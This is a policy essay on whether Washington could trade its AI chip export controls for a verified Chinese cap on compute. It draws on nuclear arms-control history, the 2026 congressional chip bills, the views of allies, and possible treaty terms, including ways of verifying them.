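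If Beijing wants better American chips, it could accept a cap on its computing power, which would bind it for years and require foreign inspection. Or it could restrict rare earths and then offer to stop, which costs it some export income for a few weeks and can be repeated whenever it likes. As long as restricting rare earths works, Beijing is unlikely to accept a compute limit in exchange for relief from chip controls. Washington could make the tactic fail by finding other suppliers or putting up with shortages, but both times Beijing used it in 2025, Washington settled within weeks.

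Trading away controls also damages relations with allies that Washington needs. CSIS argues that when the United States trades away measures it once called non-negotiable, its allies doubt the purpose of any controls it asks them to adopt and fear bearing the cost alone if it later drops them.

Supporters of trading relief for limits can reply that the deals show controls can be exchanged. In 2025 the president delivered relief within weeks and without a vote in Congress, which Nixon and Ford could not do for Moscow. Beijing cared enough about American restrictions to suspend its own in return. The two governments kept the Busan truce for over a year and agreed to extend it.

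Some of the critics' reasoning supports this reply. Just Security says Trump's instinct to use chips as leverage "isn't wrong" and objects to trading that leverage for soybeans, although it also says some technologies are too important to treat as trade goods at all. In CSIS's account of how export controls used to work, governments eased them when a rival's behaviour changed or a danger receded. A verified limit on Chinese AI would be such a change, and nothing in that older practice rules out easing controls in exchange for it.

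But the 2025 trades are little evidence of what Beijing would concede for more valuable technology. Washington traded only controls that were brand new or that covered chips near the bottom of Nvidia's range, like the H20. It allowed sales of the more valuable H200 without asking Beijing for anything in return. It has never offered Blackwells or chipmaking tools, which a bargain over compute limits would probably have to include.

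The deals pose a different problem for using the lead as leverage, which requires controls that keep getting tighter. CSIS says the Busan truce froze every export control action that might affect China. If Washington has to stop tightening controls each time it needs rare earths, the eighteen-month lead that McGuire wants will take much longer to build.

### Congress

Congress is about to make the controls harder to trade. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the negotiations, and adds that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

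- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. As first introduced, it would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and a House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.
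- **The Chip Security Act** would require exported AI chips to carry a means of tracking their location, or sellers to monitor their stock, so that chips do not end up in China.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools.

Accounts differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Eastland says at least eighteen months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised draft that would make the ban permanent. If the bill becomes law this month with an eighteen-month ban, the president could offer Blackwells in negotiations again from about June 2028, when Trump would have seven months left in office. Under a permanent ban, no president could offer them without a new law.

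Chip controls clearly met only one of the conditions that made the Iran deal workable, which was that the president could ease them quickly. The AI Overwatch Act would remove that power for the chips Beijing wants most. Jackson and Stevenson constrained Kissinger in a similar way in 1974, when they made promised trade benefits depend on Congress.

A law could also help a negotiator. A president would have a better reason to hold out for something larger if he could say that Congress will not accept soybean purchases in exchange for chips, and Beijing could no longer hope to get the chips by restricting rare earths for a few weeks. For that to work, the law would have to state what China must do to end the ban. The reported terms name no such concession, so Chinese officials could not learn from the bill what to offer.

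In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a measure that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Any president who now offered Beijing better chips would have to explain why this was not another favour to Nvidia.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with a margin of 56 to 44 in the Senate. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three chip bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many in her party also want binding safety rules for American AI companies, and that Trump resists such rules. He regards the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, and encourages it to police itself.

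To trade the controls for mutual limits, Washington would have to allow more chip sales to China and restrain American AI companies. Trump has been willing to allow more sales but resists restraining the companies, while the new majority leans toward restraining them and against more sales. Ratifying a treaty would take 67 Senate votes, so at least eleven Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. Many advocates of regulation want safety audits, which fall far short of a cap on compute.

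### Allies who share the controls

Washington can decide alone whether Nvidia sells a chip, but the most important chipmaking tools come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Under the MATCH Act, the administration would have 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to negotiate matching restrictions with such countries. If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American rules on their companies. The final text softens one provision and would let firms like ASML, with American permission, keep servicing machines already in China.

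The Dutch government wants to stop the bill, its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing on 25 November (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this year, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, and its finance chief argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML is defending its revenue, but the same concern appears in Rhodium Group's analysis of indigenization.

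Dutch reluctance to restrict sales of chipmaking tools could both help and hurt a bargain. The Netherlands would gladly sell again if Washington and Beijing reached a deal, so it would be easy to lift the controls on tools. But if The Hague loosened its rules earlier, Beijing would get the tools without accepting any limit. The United States can try to prevent that by threatening to apply American rules to ASML, but the resentment this causes would make the next request to the Dutch harder.

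Allies also suffer from retaliation that truces between Washington and Beijing do not cover. In January 2026 China placed export controls on Japan, and CSIS reports that rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 per cent in the first two months. A Japanese minister asked to tighten tool exports for the sake of a future US–China agreement would want to know what Japan would gain.

### The case against any exchange

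Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and Michael Hochberg, a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur, think Washington should never trade the controls for limits on AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) argues that the United States should deny AI technology to China as broadly as possible and build its own as fast as it can.

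Their argument starts from the claim that American courts and regulators would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it. They compare the cheating they expect from China with German violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other signatories knew about and did not punish, and with Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

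They also think AI is poorly suited to limits. Inspectors can count missiles, but an inventory of AI models wouldn't show whether a model is being used to write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They want Washington to use the control it does have, over inputs such as chips and the machines that make them, only to deny China access.

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with McGuire about Beijing's motives. McGuire believes China will refuse limits because it is only a little behind and expects to catch up. Dodge and Hochberg believe China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and would benefit from speeding up while everyone else slowed down. The two sides may have different agreements in mind, since Beijing could welcome a loose one that it expected to evade and reject one with real inspections. But if Dodge and Hochberg are right that being behind already makes China want limits,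 then Washington has the leverage that McGuire hopes to create, and Dodge and Hochberg would leave it unused.

The leaks they cite as evidence against limits would also weaken their own policy of denial. They point to smuggled Nvidia servers and Chinese companies renting restricted chips through cloud services, and conclude that no AI arms control regime could secure compliance. Better enforcement would help both limits and denial, because a tracking system that keeps chips out of China would also make it easier to count the chips a country holds.

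Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could achieve the longer figure. The range needs some caution because it appears in a part of the article that the AI model Claude largely wrote and the two authors edited, according to its opening note, and because one of the four works cited for it is a study of how to protect model files from theft. If the range is right, Washington would keep between a third and a little over half of its present control after eight years, which is how long the INF process took.

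They do not say what should happen when that control is gone. By their own account, China would then be a capable AI power with no agreed limits, and the United States would have little left to withhold. They would answer that an agreement with Beijing would restrain only the United States, so the United States should reach that point with the largest possible lead. That answer depends on whether any limit on Chinese AI could be verified. If one could, their policy would give up the chance to obtain it while lifting the controls was still worth something to Beijing.

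## Whether Beijing would accept limits while behind

McGuire expects Beijing to accept limits on AI once it falls far enough behind. Salib and Goldstein expect it to refuse any deal that keeps it in second place, and Dodge and Hochberg think it already wants limits because it is behind. The AI talks so far don't settle the disagreement, because Washington is not known to have asked Beijing to cap its compute. The record on nuclear weapons is longer. China has trailed the United States in them since its first test in 1964, and other governments have pressed it to accept limits for most of that time.

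### Nuclear limits that China refused and accepted

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Beijing denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in the open air the following year. The treaty applied the same rule to everyone, but obeying it would probably have kept China from developing a bomb. The Soviet Union was also behind, since the United States had several times as many warheads, but it signed, having just finished a large series of tests.

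For two decades Beijing criticised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, although China is one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. When it joined in 1992, China accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but no ceiling on its arsenal.

Beijing gave up more when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, on the day it opened for signature. China kept testing during the negotiations, after the United States and Russia had stopped, and held its last test that July. By then it had carried out at least 45 tests, and the United States more than a thousand. Because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, China could never catch up in test data without breaking it. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

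The best evidence for McGuire's argument in China's nuclear history is Beijing's signing of the 1996 test ban. China was far behind the United States, yet it accepted a limit that bound both countries, which counts against the idea that Beijing never accepts second place. But Washington had not widened its lead to obtain the signature. It had stopped testing in 1992, and Beijing signed only after completing its own series of tests. In both test bans, Beijing seems to have cared less about matching the United States than about whether the treaty would leave it with the weapons it needed.

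That reading fits warhead numbers less well. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) puts China's stockpile in the low 200s, against about 3,800 warheads for the United States and nearly 4,500 for Russia. Beijing refused to join the other two in reductions then. It still refuses with more than 600 warheads, and it has never said how many would be enough.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Beijing says it will not consider reducing its nuclear arsenal until Washington and Moscow reduce theirs, although it supports the 1996 test ban treaty and a proposed ban on producing material for bombs. The production ban is the closest nuclear equivalent to a cap on making chips, because it would stop every country from adding to its stock. The other four recognised nuclear powers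 have announced that they no longer produce such material for weapons. China, which has far less of it than the United States or Russia, has made no such announcement.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, Beijing again said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit of the largest nuclear powers. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads had expired in February, and Trump wanted a new one that included China. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

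Trump, Xi and Putin did not agree to any limits. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. He also called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons, which would immediately make China equal to the other two, but none of the three is planning this.

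### Washington's threat to outspend China

In 2020 the Trump administration tried a version of negotiating from strength with Beijing. Its arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, claimed that Washington had mastered arms races and could spend a rival "into oblivion", according to Hiim and Trøan. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that senior officials had considered resuming nuclear tests to force China into talks (Zhao 2020). He estimated that the American stockpile was then almost twelve times the size of China's.

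Beijing stayed away from the talks and expanded its nuclear arsenal faster. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Zhao cites American assessments that China's stockpile has almost tripled since 2019. He writes that Beijing made its clearest commitment to faster expansion in early 2021, after the first Trump administration had attacked China's political system during the COVID-19 pandemic.

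McGuire could fairly reply that Washington never carried out the threat, since it did not enlarge its stockpile or test a weapon, and that China's build-up had begun before Billingslea spoke. In Fearon's terms, the threat was only a statement, which is weak evidence of strength. But the United States also had actual strength, with a stockpile twelve times larger than China's, and that did not bring Beijing to negotiate either.

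Zhao's explanation is that Chinese leaders believe a larger nuclear arsenal will make American officials treat China as a peer and keep away from its core interests, and that they see Trump's caution over Taiwan and his interest in business deals since 2025 as proof. Zhao had already written in *The real motives for China's nuclear expansion* (2024) that Beijing rejects any dialogue held from a position of American superiority.

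If Zhao is right, Washington and Beijing each think they will get better terms by negotiating after they have grown stronger, so whichever is behind wants to wait. American officials who tighten the controls to prepare for talks would therefore give Beijing a reason to postpone those talks.

Zhao also explains why fear might lead Beijing to build weapons, whereas McGuire expects it to lead to negotiation. Many Chinese strategists think Washington intervenes against militarily weak governments, and the American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 strengthened that belief. A Chinese official who thinks this way would respond to a wider AI gap by trying to close it, for fear that weakness would invite attack.

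### How Chinese strategists describe arms control

Hiim and Trøan, two Norwegian researchers, traced a decade of Chinese writing on nuclear arms control. Many of the strategists they read see American proposals as a trap to lock in American superiority and win the moral high ground. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, describes arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. It sees some benefit for China in US–Russian agreements, which reduce the risk of nuclear war, but warns that their success would increase the pressure on China to join.

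They also feared demands for openness, because China's smaller force relies more on keeping its location secret. Inspections to check a compute cap would raise a similar worry, since inspectors would learn where China's data centres are and what equipment they hold.

American supporters of negotiating from strength cite the signing of the INF Treaty in 1987, but a Chinese reader is more likely to remember the US withdrawal in 2019. The United States accused Russia of cheating, and Chinese officials called the accusation a pretext for deploying new missiles in Europe and Asia. In *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, Ling Shengli of China Foreign Affairs University wrote that the withdrawal was "entirely logical", since Washington keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

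An older grievance concerns the "unequal treaties" that Britain and other powers imposed on China after it lost the Opium Wars in the nineteenth century. The treaties took territory, restricted China's power to set tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. In *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), Zhao says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, and that the unequal treaties made officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

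Officials don't always follow that instinct. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted harsher terms than most members, including rules that made it easier for importing countries to impose anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods for fifteen years. China was much poorer than its negotiating partners, and it signed because it wanted access to their markets, which would help it grow. This supports the idea that Beijing would accept limits in exchange for relief from chip controls more than the idea that a US lead would pressure it into accepting them.

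Some of the resistance comes from China's internal politics. Xi has purged senior commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear weapons. Zhao writes that generals now fear seeming disloyal and are less willing to support risky ideas such as arms control. Gorbachev moved towards the INF Treaty after an adviser urged him in writing to change the Soviet position. A Chinese adviser who recommended a compute cap would take a larger personal risk than Gorbachev's adviser did, especially if the cap looked like a concession to American pressure.

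### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Since 2024 Washington and Beijing have held several talks on AI and reached a few understandings. None of them limits compute.

| Date | What the two governments did | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held official talks on AI safety in Geneva | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Agreed that a human, never an AI, would decide on using nuclear weapons | One military use of AI |
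| October 2025 | Agreed at Busan to "work together" on AI | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Nothing; neither side has defined an incident |
| November 2026 | Expected, by Bessent's account, to exchange methods of testing models before release | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Military uses of AI, with no written text |

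Accounts of the Geneva talks differ. McGuire says that Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* cites people familiar with the talks who said that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. If the second account is right, Beijing demanded a major concession just to begin talking about AI safety. It had used this tactic with American negotiators before, when it broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

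By 2026 Beijing had dropped the condition, if it ever set one. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the delegations led by He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI on 20 September during their economic and trade talks in New York. The chip controls were still in force, but Washington had loosened them, so supporters of pressure and supporters of relief could each credit their own approach for the change. Agreeing to talk was not much of a concession, because Beijing had long wanted a regular dialogue on AI safety, as McGuire notes.

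Five days after the New York talks, following the Trump–Xi summit in Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in advance that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

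Bessent described the plans for Shenzhen in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. In this account, Washington was not asking China to build or use less AI.

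After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. A strict rule would therefore require Beijing to give up something its military wants, and it is hard to know whether Xi accepted one because only Bessent's summary is public. Beijing gave up less in the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, since neither government wanted to let a machine launch them.

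As far as the public record shows, Beijing hasn't refused a compute cap in any of these talks, and Washington hasn't offered one. Trump opposes new rules that might slow American companies. The talks are therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would answer a serious proposal, but they do show that it will accept hotlines, shared principles and expert exchanges while it is behind, as it will in nuclear diplomacy.

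### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Chinese diplomats have floated "pausing" AI development. Since soon after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing has pushed for international cooperation on AI and a United Nations body to oversee it. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

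Beijing's plan would also have Western countries share AI hardware and software with poorer ones, so a slowdown on Chinese terms would come with wider access to technology. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks Beijing's concern about safety is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. The documents DeepSeek published with its V4 model give his view some support, because they omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. But China's intelligence chief has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), and he had no obvious reason to perform for an American audience.

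When Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry answered that all parties should work together on AI. *Global Times* called his essay a Cold War playbook. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), a Spanish-language report, the *Global Times* editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese development and widen the technology gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial listed his proposals to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, crack down on distillation, and protect American models from theft.

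That fairly describes using a lead as leverage, although Amodei has not said that the controls would get Beijing to negotiate. The editorial suggests that Beijing knows the strategy and has described it to Chinese readers as an attempt at containment, though an editorial is not a negotiating position. If Beijing signed an agreement after the gap had widened, its newspapers would already have taught the public to see it as a defeat.

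Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the objection more calmly in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. She said the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced compute.

### Would a wider gap change minds?

McGuire's claim is about a situation that hasn't existed. He thinks Beijing refuses limits because it expects to catch up. China's refusal to discuss a ceiling on nuclear warheads while its arsenal grows quickly fits that view. He could add that the strategists Zhao describes have never faced an American lead that was both very wide and clearly growing.

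The closest thing to a test came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company withheld it from general release. Chinese state media were sceptical at first, then acknowledged its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". Five months later Beijing agreed to the incident channel. McGuire can reasonably take this as evidence that a frightening American system made Beijing more willing to talk. But Beijing became no more willing to accept a limit. Some Chinese commentators on Mythos suspected that American laboratories use safety concerns to control the technology's development, and some commentators in China feared that sharing safety data would expose the country's secrets.

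China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay on what Washington should do after Mythos, expects the opposite of what McGuire does. It argues that, if nuclear history is a guide, a credible conversation about controlling AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. This overstates the history, since Moscow signed the 1963 test ban while behind and Beijing signed the 1996 one while much further behind. The essay's other argument is stronger. It says that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. It also says that if Beijing is unsure it can control advanced models, it might put good-enough AI into its hardware and try to stop the United States from profiting from its lead. None of these steps would require China to sign an agreement.

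Hiim and Trøan warn that American pressure to join talks may backfire because Chinese leaders find it hard to be seen giving in. Knopf cites research on crisis bargaining which also finds that coercion alone tends to harden the other side's position. A Chinese newspaper's claim that pressure never works is weaker evidence, because Beijing would want Washington to believe it whether or not it was true. For instance, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* quotes an expert who says that blockades will force Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster.

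Whether Beijing would accept limits while behind depends largely on how important it thinks AI is. China signed the 1996 nuclear test ban while behind because a modest arsenal was enough to deter an attack. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, as Chinese experts tend to, they might accept a lower cap than America's, provided it left enough compute for industry. But then an American lead would not frighten them much, and the pressure McGuire is counting on would have little effect. If they came to think that the leading country would dominate the others, they would fear the lead as he hopes, but they would also have a much stronger reason to refuse any cap that left them behind, and to suspect that Washington would use its remaining lead against them after they signed.

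McGuire's plan therefore requires Chinese leaders to fear American AI enough to want it restrained, to be sure that they cannot catch up, and to be confident that Washington would keep an agreement it had the power to break. Gorbachev may have come close to this view in 1987, after meeting Reagan several times and concluding that Reagan did not want war. Xi and Trump have met often in 2026, but Washington tightened the chip controls three days before their Shenzhen meeting.

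Zhao doubts that American demands alone will move Beijing. He thinks it responds more to pressure from many countries, because it wants to look like a responsible nuclear power. In *View From Beijing* (2020), he wrote that Washington would probably have to offer confidence-building measures to draw China into nuclear arms control. In 2026 he suggested that the two sides first discuss what each would need for reassurance, and that the United States then limit its nuclear deployments in the Asia-Pacific in exchange for limits on China's short-range weapons. Hiim and Trøan similarly think Washington would have to be willing to negotiate over missile defence, the American capability that worries Chinese strategists most.

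Pressure from many countries is also harder to organise than it was in 1996. Zhao notes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council are now strengthening their nuclear forces, and that other governments increasingly accept Beijing's claim that Washington is the greater threat to stability. The chip controls depend on a smaller group, the few allies that make chips and chipmaking tools, and one of them, the Netherlands, is trying to stop Congress from tightening the controls.

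## What an exchange of controls for compute limits would contain

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published terms for a compute limit, so arguments about who would accept one have not been about a specific agreement. The terms would have to specify what both countries limit, the level for each, and who moves first. The order matters because chips, rules and promises differ in how easily a government can take them back.

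### What negotiators could cap

A common proposal is a ceiling on the size of a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations chips perform. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals often use initial thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for a run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day, and one a tenth as fast would need under two weeks. Both countries could therefore reach the ceiling, which might suit a government that insists on equality. But the country with more chips could still run more models and more experiments.

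A ceiling that low would also forbid much of what companies already do. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many operations, by the figure in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Any fixed ceiling would also go out of date as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly, but Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate each revision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the two countries, adds a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, evidently on the assumption that a training ceiling would not be enough.

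A cap on installed chips limits everything a country does with AI and gives inspectors something to count. The Biden administration set similar limits in its AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025. According to a May 2025 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, the rule would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards buy compute equal to up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, and let trusted US companies place up to 7 per cent of their compute in any one of a broad group of countries. Washington set those limits alone, and they covered only exports, but they used a unit that would also work for a negotiated cap.

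Negotiators could also cap the number of chips each side makes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only two of which include production caps. In a US–China treaty, the US cap would fall mainly on TSMC, so Taiwan would have to cooperate with a treaty signed by China, which claims Taiwan as its territory.

| What the agreement caps | What inspectors must establish | Main way around it |
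|---|---|---|
| Training runs | What the chips are computing | Better algorithms, or a run split among several sites |
| Installed AI chips | How many chips there are, and where | Hidden data centres |
| Chip output | What the factories produce | Smuggled or rented chips |

### A worked example

Suppose the United States has 100 units of installed compute and China has 10. The numbers are invented.

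| Terms | US stock | Chinese stock | China's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, today | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Equal cap at 50 | 50 | Up to 50 | Up to 50% |
| Fixed ratio of ten to one | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Equal cap at 100, with chip sales | 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 50% |
| Rising Chinese cap, with chip sales | 100 | 25, later 80 | 20%, later 44% |

The bargaining model gives a rough idea of which terms could work, if we assume that each country's share of the advantage from AI equals its share of the chips. In the model's first case, China expects a share of 0.2 from a race (more than it has now, because it hopes to catch up), and both governments accept any Chinese share from 0.1 to 0.3. If the American stock is 100 units, the Chinese cap must be between about 11 and 43 units. The ten-to-one ratio gives Beijing slightly too little, and both equal caps give it far more than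 Washington would accept.

Tighter controls could change that. If they cut China's expected share to 0.1, Beijing would accept the ten-to-one ratio, and Washington would refuse any Chinese cap above 25. A strategy of using the lead as leverage would produce terms like these, because both the controls and the gap would stay. Beijing would gain only if it expected to fall further behind without a freeze. If the American and Chinese stocks were heading for 400 and 20, a freeze at 100 and 10 would spare China a gap of twenty to one. If they were heading for 200 and 60, the freeze would take away China's chance to catch up. And if Salib and Goldstein are right that Beijing will never accept permanent second place, it would refuse the ratio in either case.

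An equal cap at 50 would suit Beijing much better. American companies would have to switch off half their chips. China could increase its compute fivefold, but if the controls remained, it would have to make most of the 40 extra units itself, so for years the cap would bind only the United States. Washington would lose the lead that McGuire wants to use for enforcement, so it's hard to see why it would agree.

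With an equal cap at 100, Washington would stop adding to its own stock and sell China up to 90 units, nine times what China has now. This is the most generous version of relief in exchange for limits, and it removes the objection about second place, but Washington would accept it only if it feared the race far more than it valued being ahead. A smaller trade is easier to imagine, with caps of 100 for the United States and 30 for China and a sale of 20 units. China's stock would triple, and its share of the total would be 23 per cent, inside the range that both would accept.

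Beijing would still be second, so it might ask for the rising cap in the last row of the table. However, Washington might not honour the later steps.

### Who moves first

Each side would rather act second, because either could back out later. The United States can stop selling chips at any time and reimpose rules it has lifted, but it can't recall chips already in Chinese data centres. China can abandon a cap at any time by switching on more chips or expelling the inspectors.

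Selling in instalments reduces the risk, as phased relief did in the Iran deal. Under caps of 100 units for the United States and 30 for China, Washington could sell the 20 units in four batches of five, each after inspectors confirm that China is within its limit. If Beijing broke the agreement after two batches, China would have 20 units, or 17 per cent of the total. If Washington had delivered everything first, China would have 30 units, or 23 per cent.

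Beijing would also have to tell inspectors where its existing ten units are before the first batch arrived. If Washington cancelled the remaining deliveries after an election, it would still know those locations. That gives Beijing one more reason to ask for a large first batch.

The obvious penalty for a breach is to restore the controls. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this would hurt because nobody can usefully stockpile the best chips. Each generation goes out of date within years or even months, so a country that loses access soon falls behind.

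But a violator might not need years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) models an agreement under which a leader and a follower both pause AI development and either might secretly resume. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An equal cap combined with chip sales would put China in that position. Restoring controls would work better against slow cheating, such as quietly exceeding the cap, than against a sprint using chips already delivered to China. To deter a sprint, the United States would have to be ready to restart its own development quickly.

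Gan also finds that a pause weakens over time if chips keep accumulating. In the paper's example, compute doubles every six months, so the time available to respond to a secret advance shrinks, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan compares these figures with Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative calibration, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism is still plausible, and it is a reason to cap chips as well as training, since research capacity grows more slowly when the stock of chips is fixed.

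### Chips that Washington could still watch or restrict

Washington would worry less about selling first if it could keep track of the chips. A chip can answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay before it replies shows the farthest away it could be. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that working prototypes exist and that Nvidia agrees it can do such checks in software. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. The method may therefore work against smugglers but not against a government's engineers. It also doesn't show what a chip is being used for.

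Belfield describes a stronger option, in which each chip needs a regularly renewed electronic certificate and slows down or stops without one. Washington could then slow or stop chips after they were delivered. Congress has been wary of this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft of the Chip Security Act avoided mandatory kill switches and deferred more invasive measures until after a study. Beijing would probably refuse such chips anyway, because if China bought 20 units with an American off switch, Washington could shut down two-thirds of its 30 units.

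A milder restriction limits how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside their own small group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and just enough bandwidth to the outside to carry text. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology. Belfield suggests selling such chips to countries that can't buy ordinary ones. The difficulty with China is that its leading laboratories want Nvidia's chips mainly for training, so demand for the restricted chips could be low.

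### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a standing rule instead of a single trade. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to states that inspectors have found compliant with safeguards. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that had not met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The members could reassess a state that came into compliance, so exclusion would not be permanent.

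He would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records its transfers. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check it at random.
3. Manufacturers build in security features such as location checks.
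4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside the agency.

Belfield argues that this rule would treat China better than the existing controls do, because it offers a path to loosening them. It would also give Beijing a stated condition for ending the controls, which Washington has never done. Several governments would administer the rule, so one American election would be less likely to overturn it.

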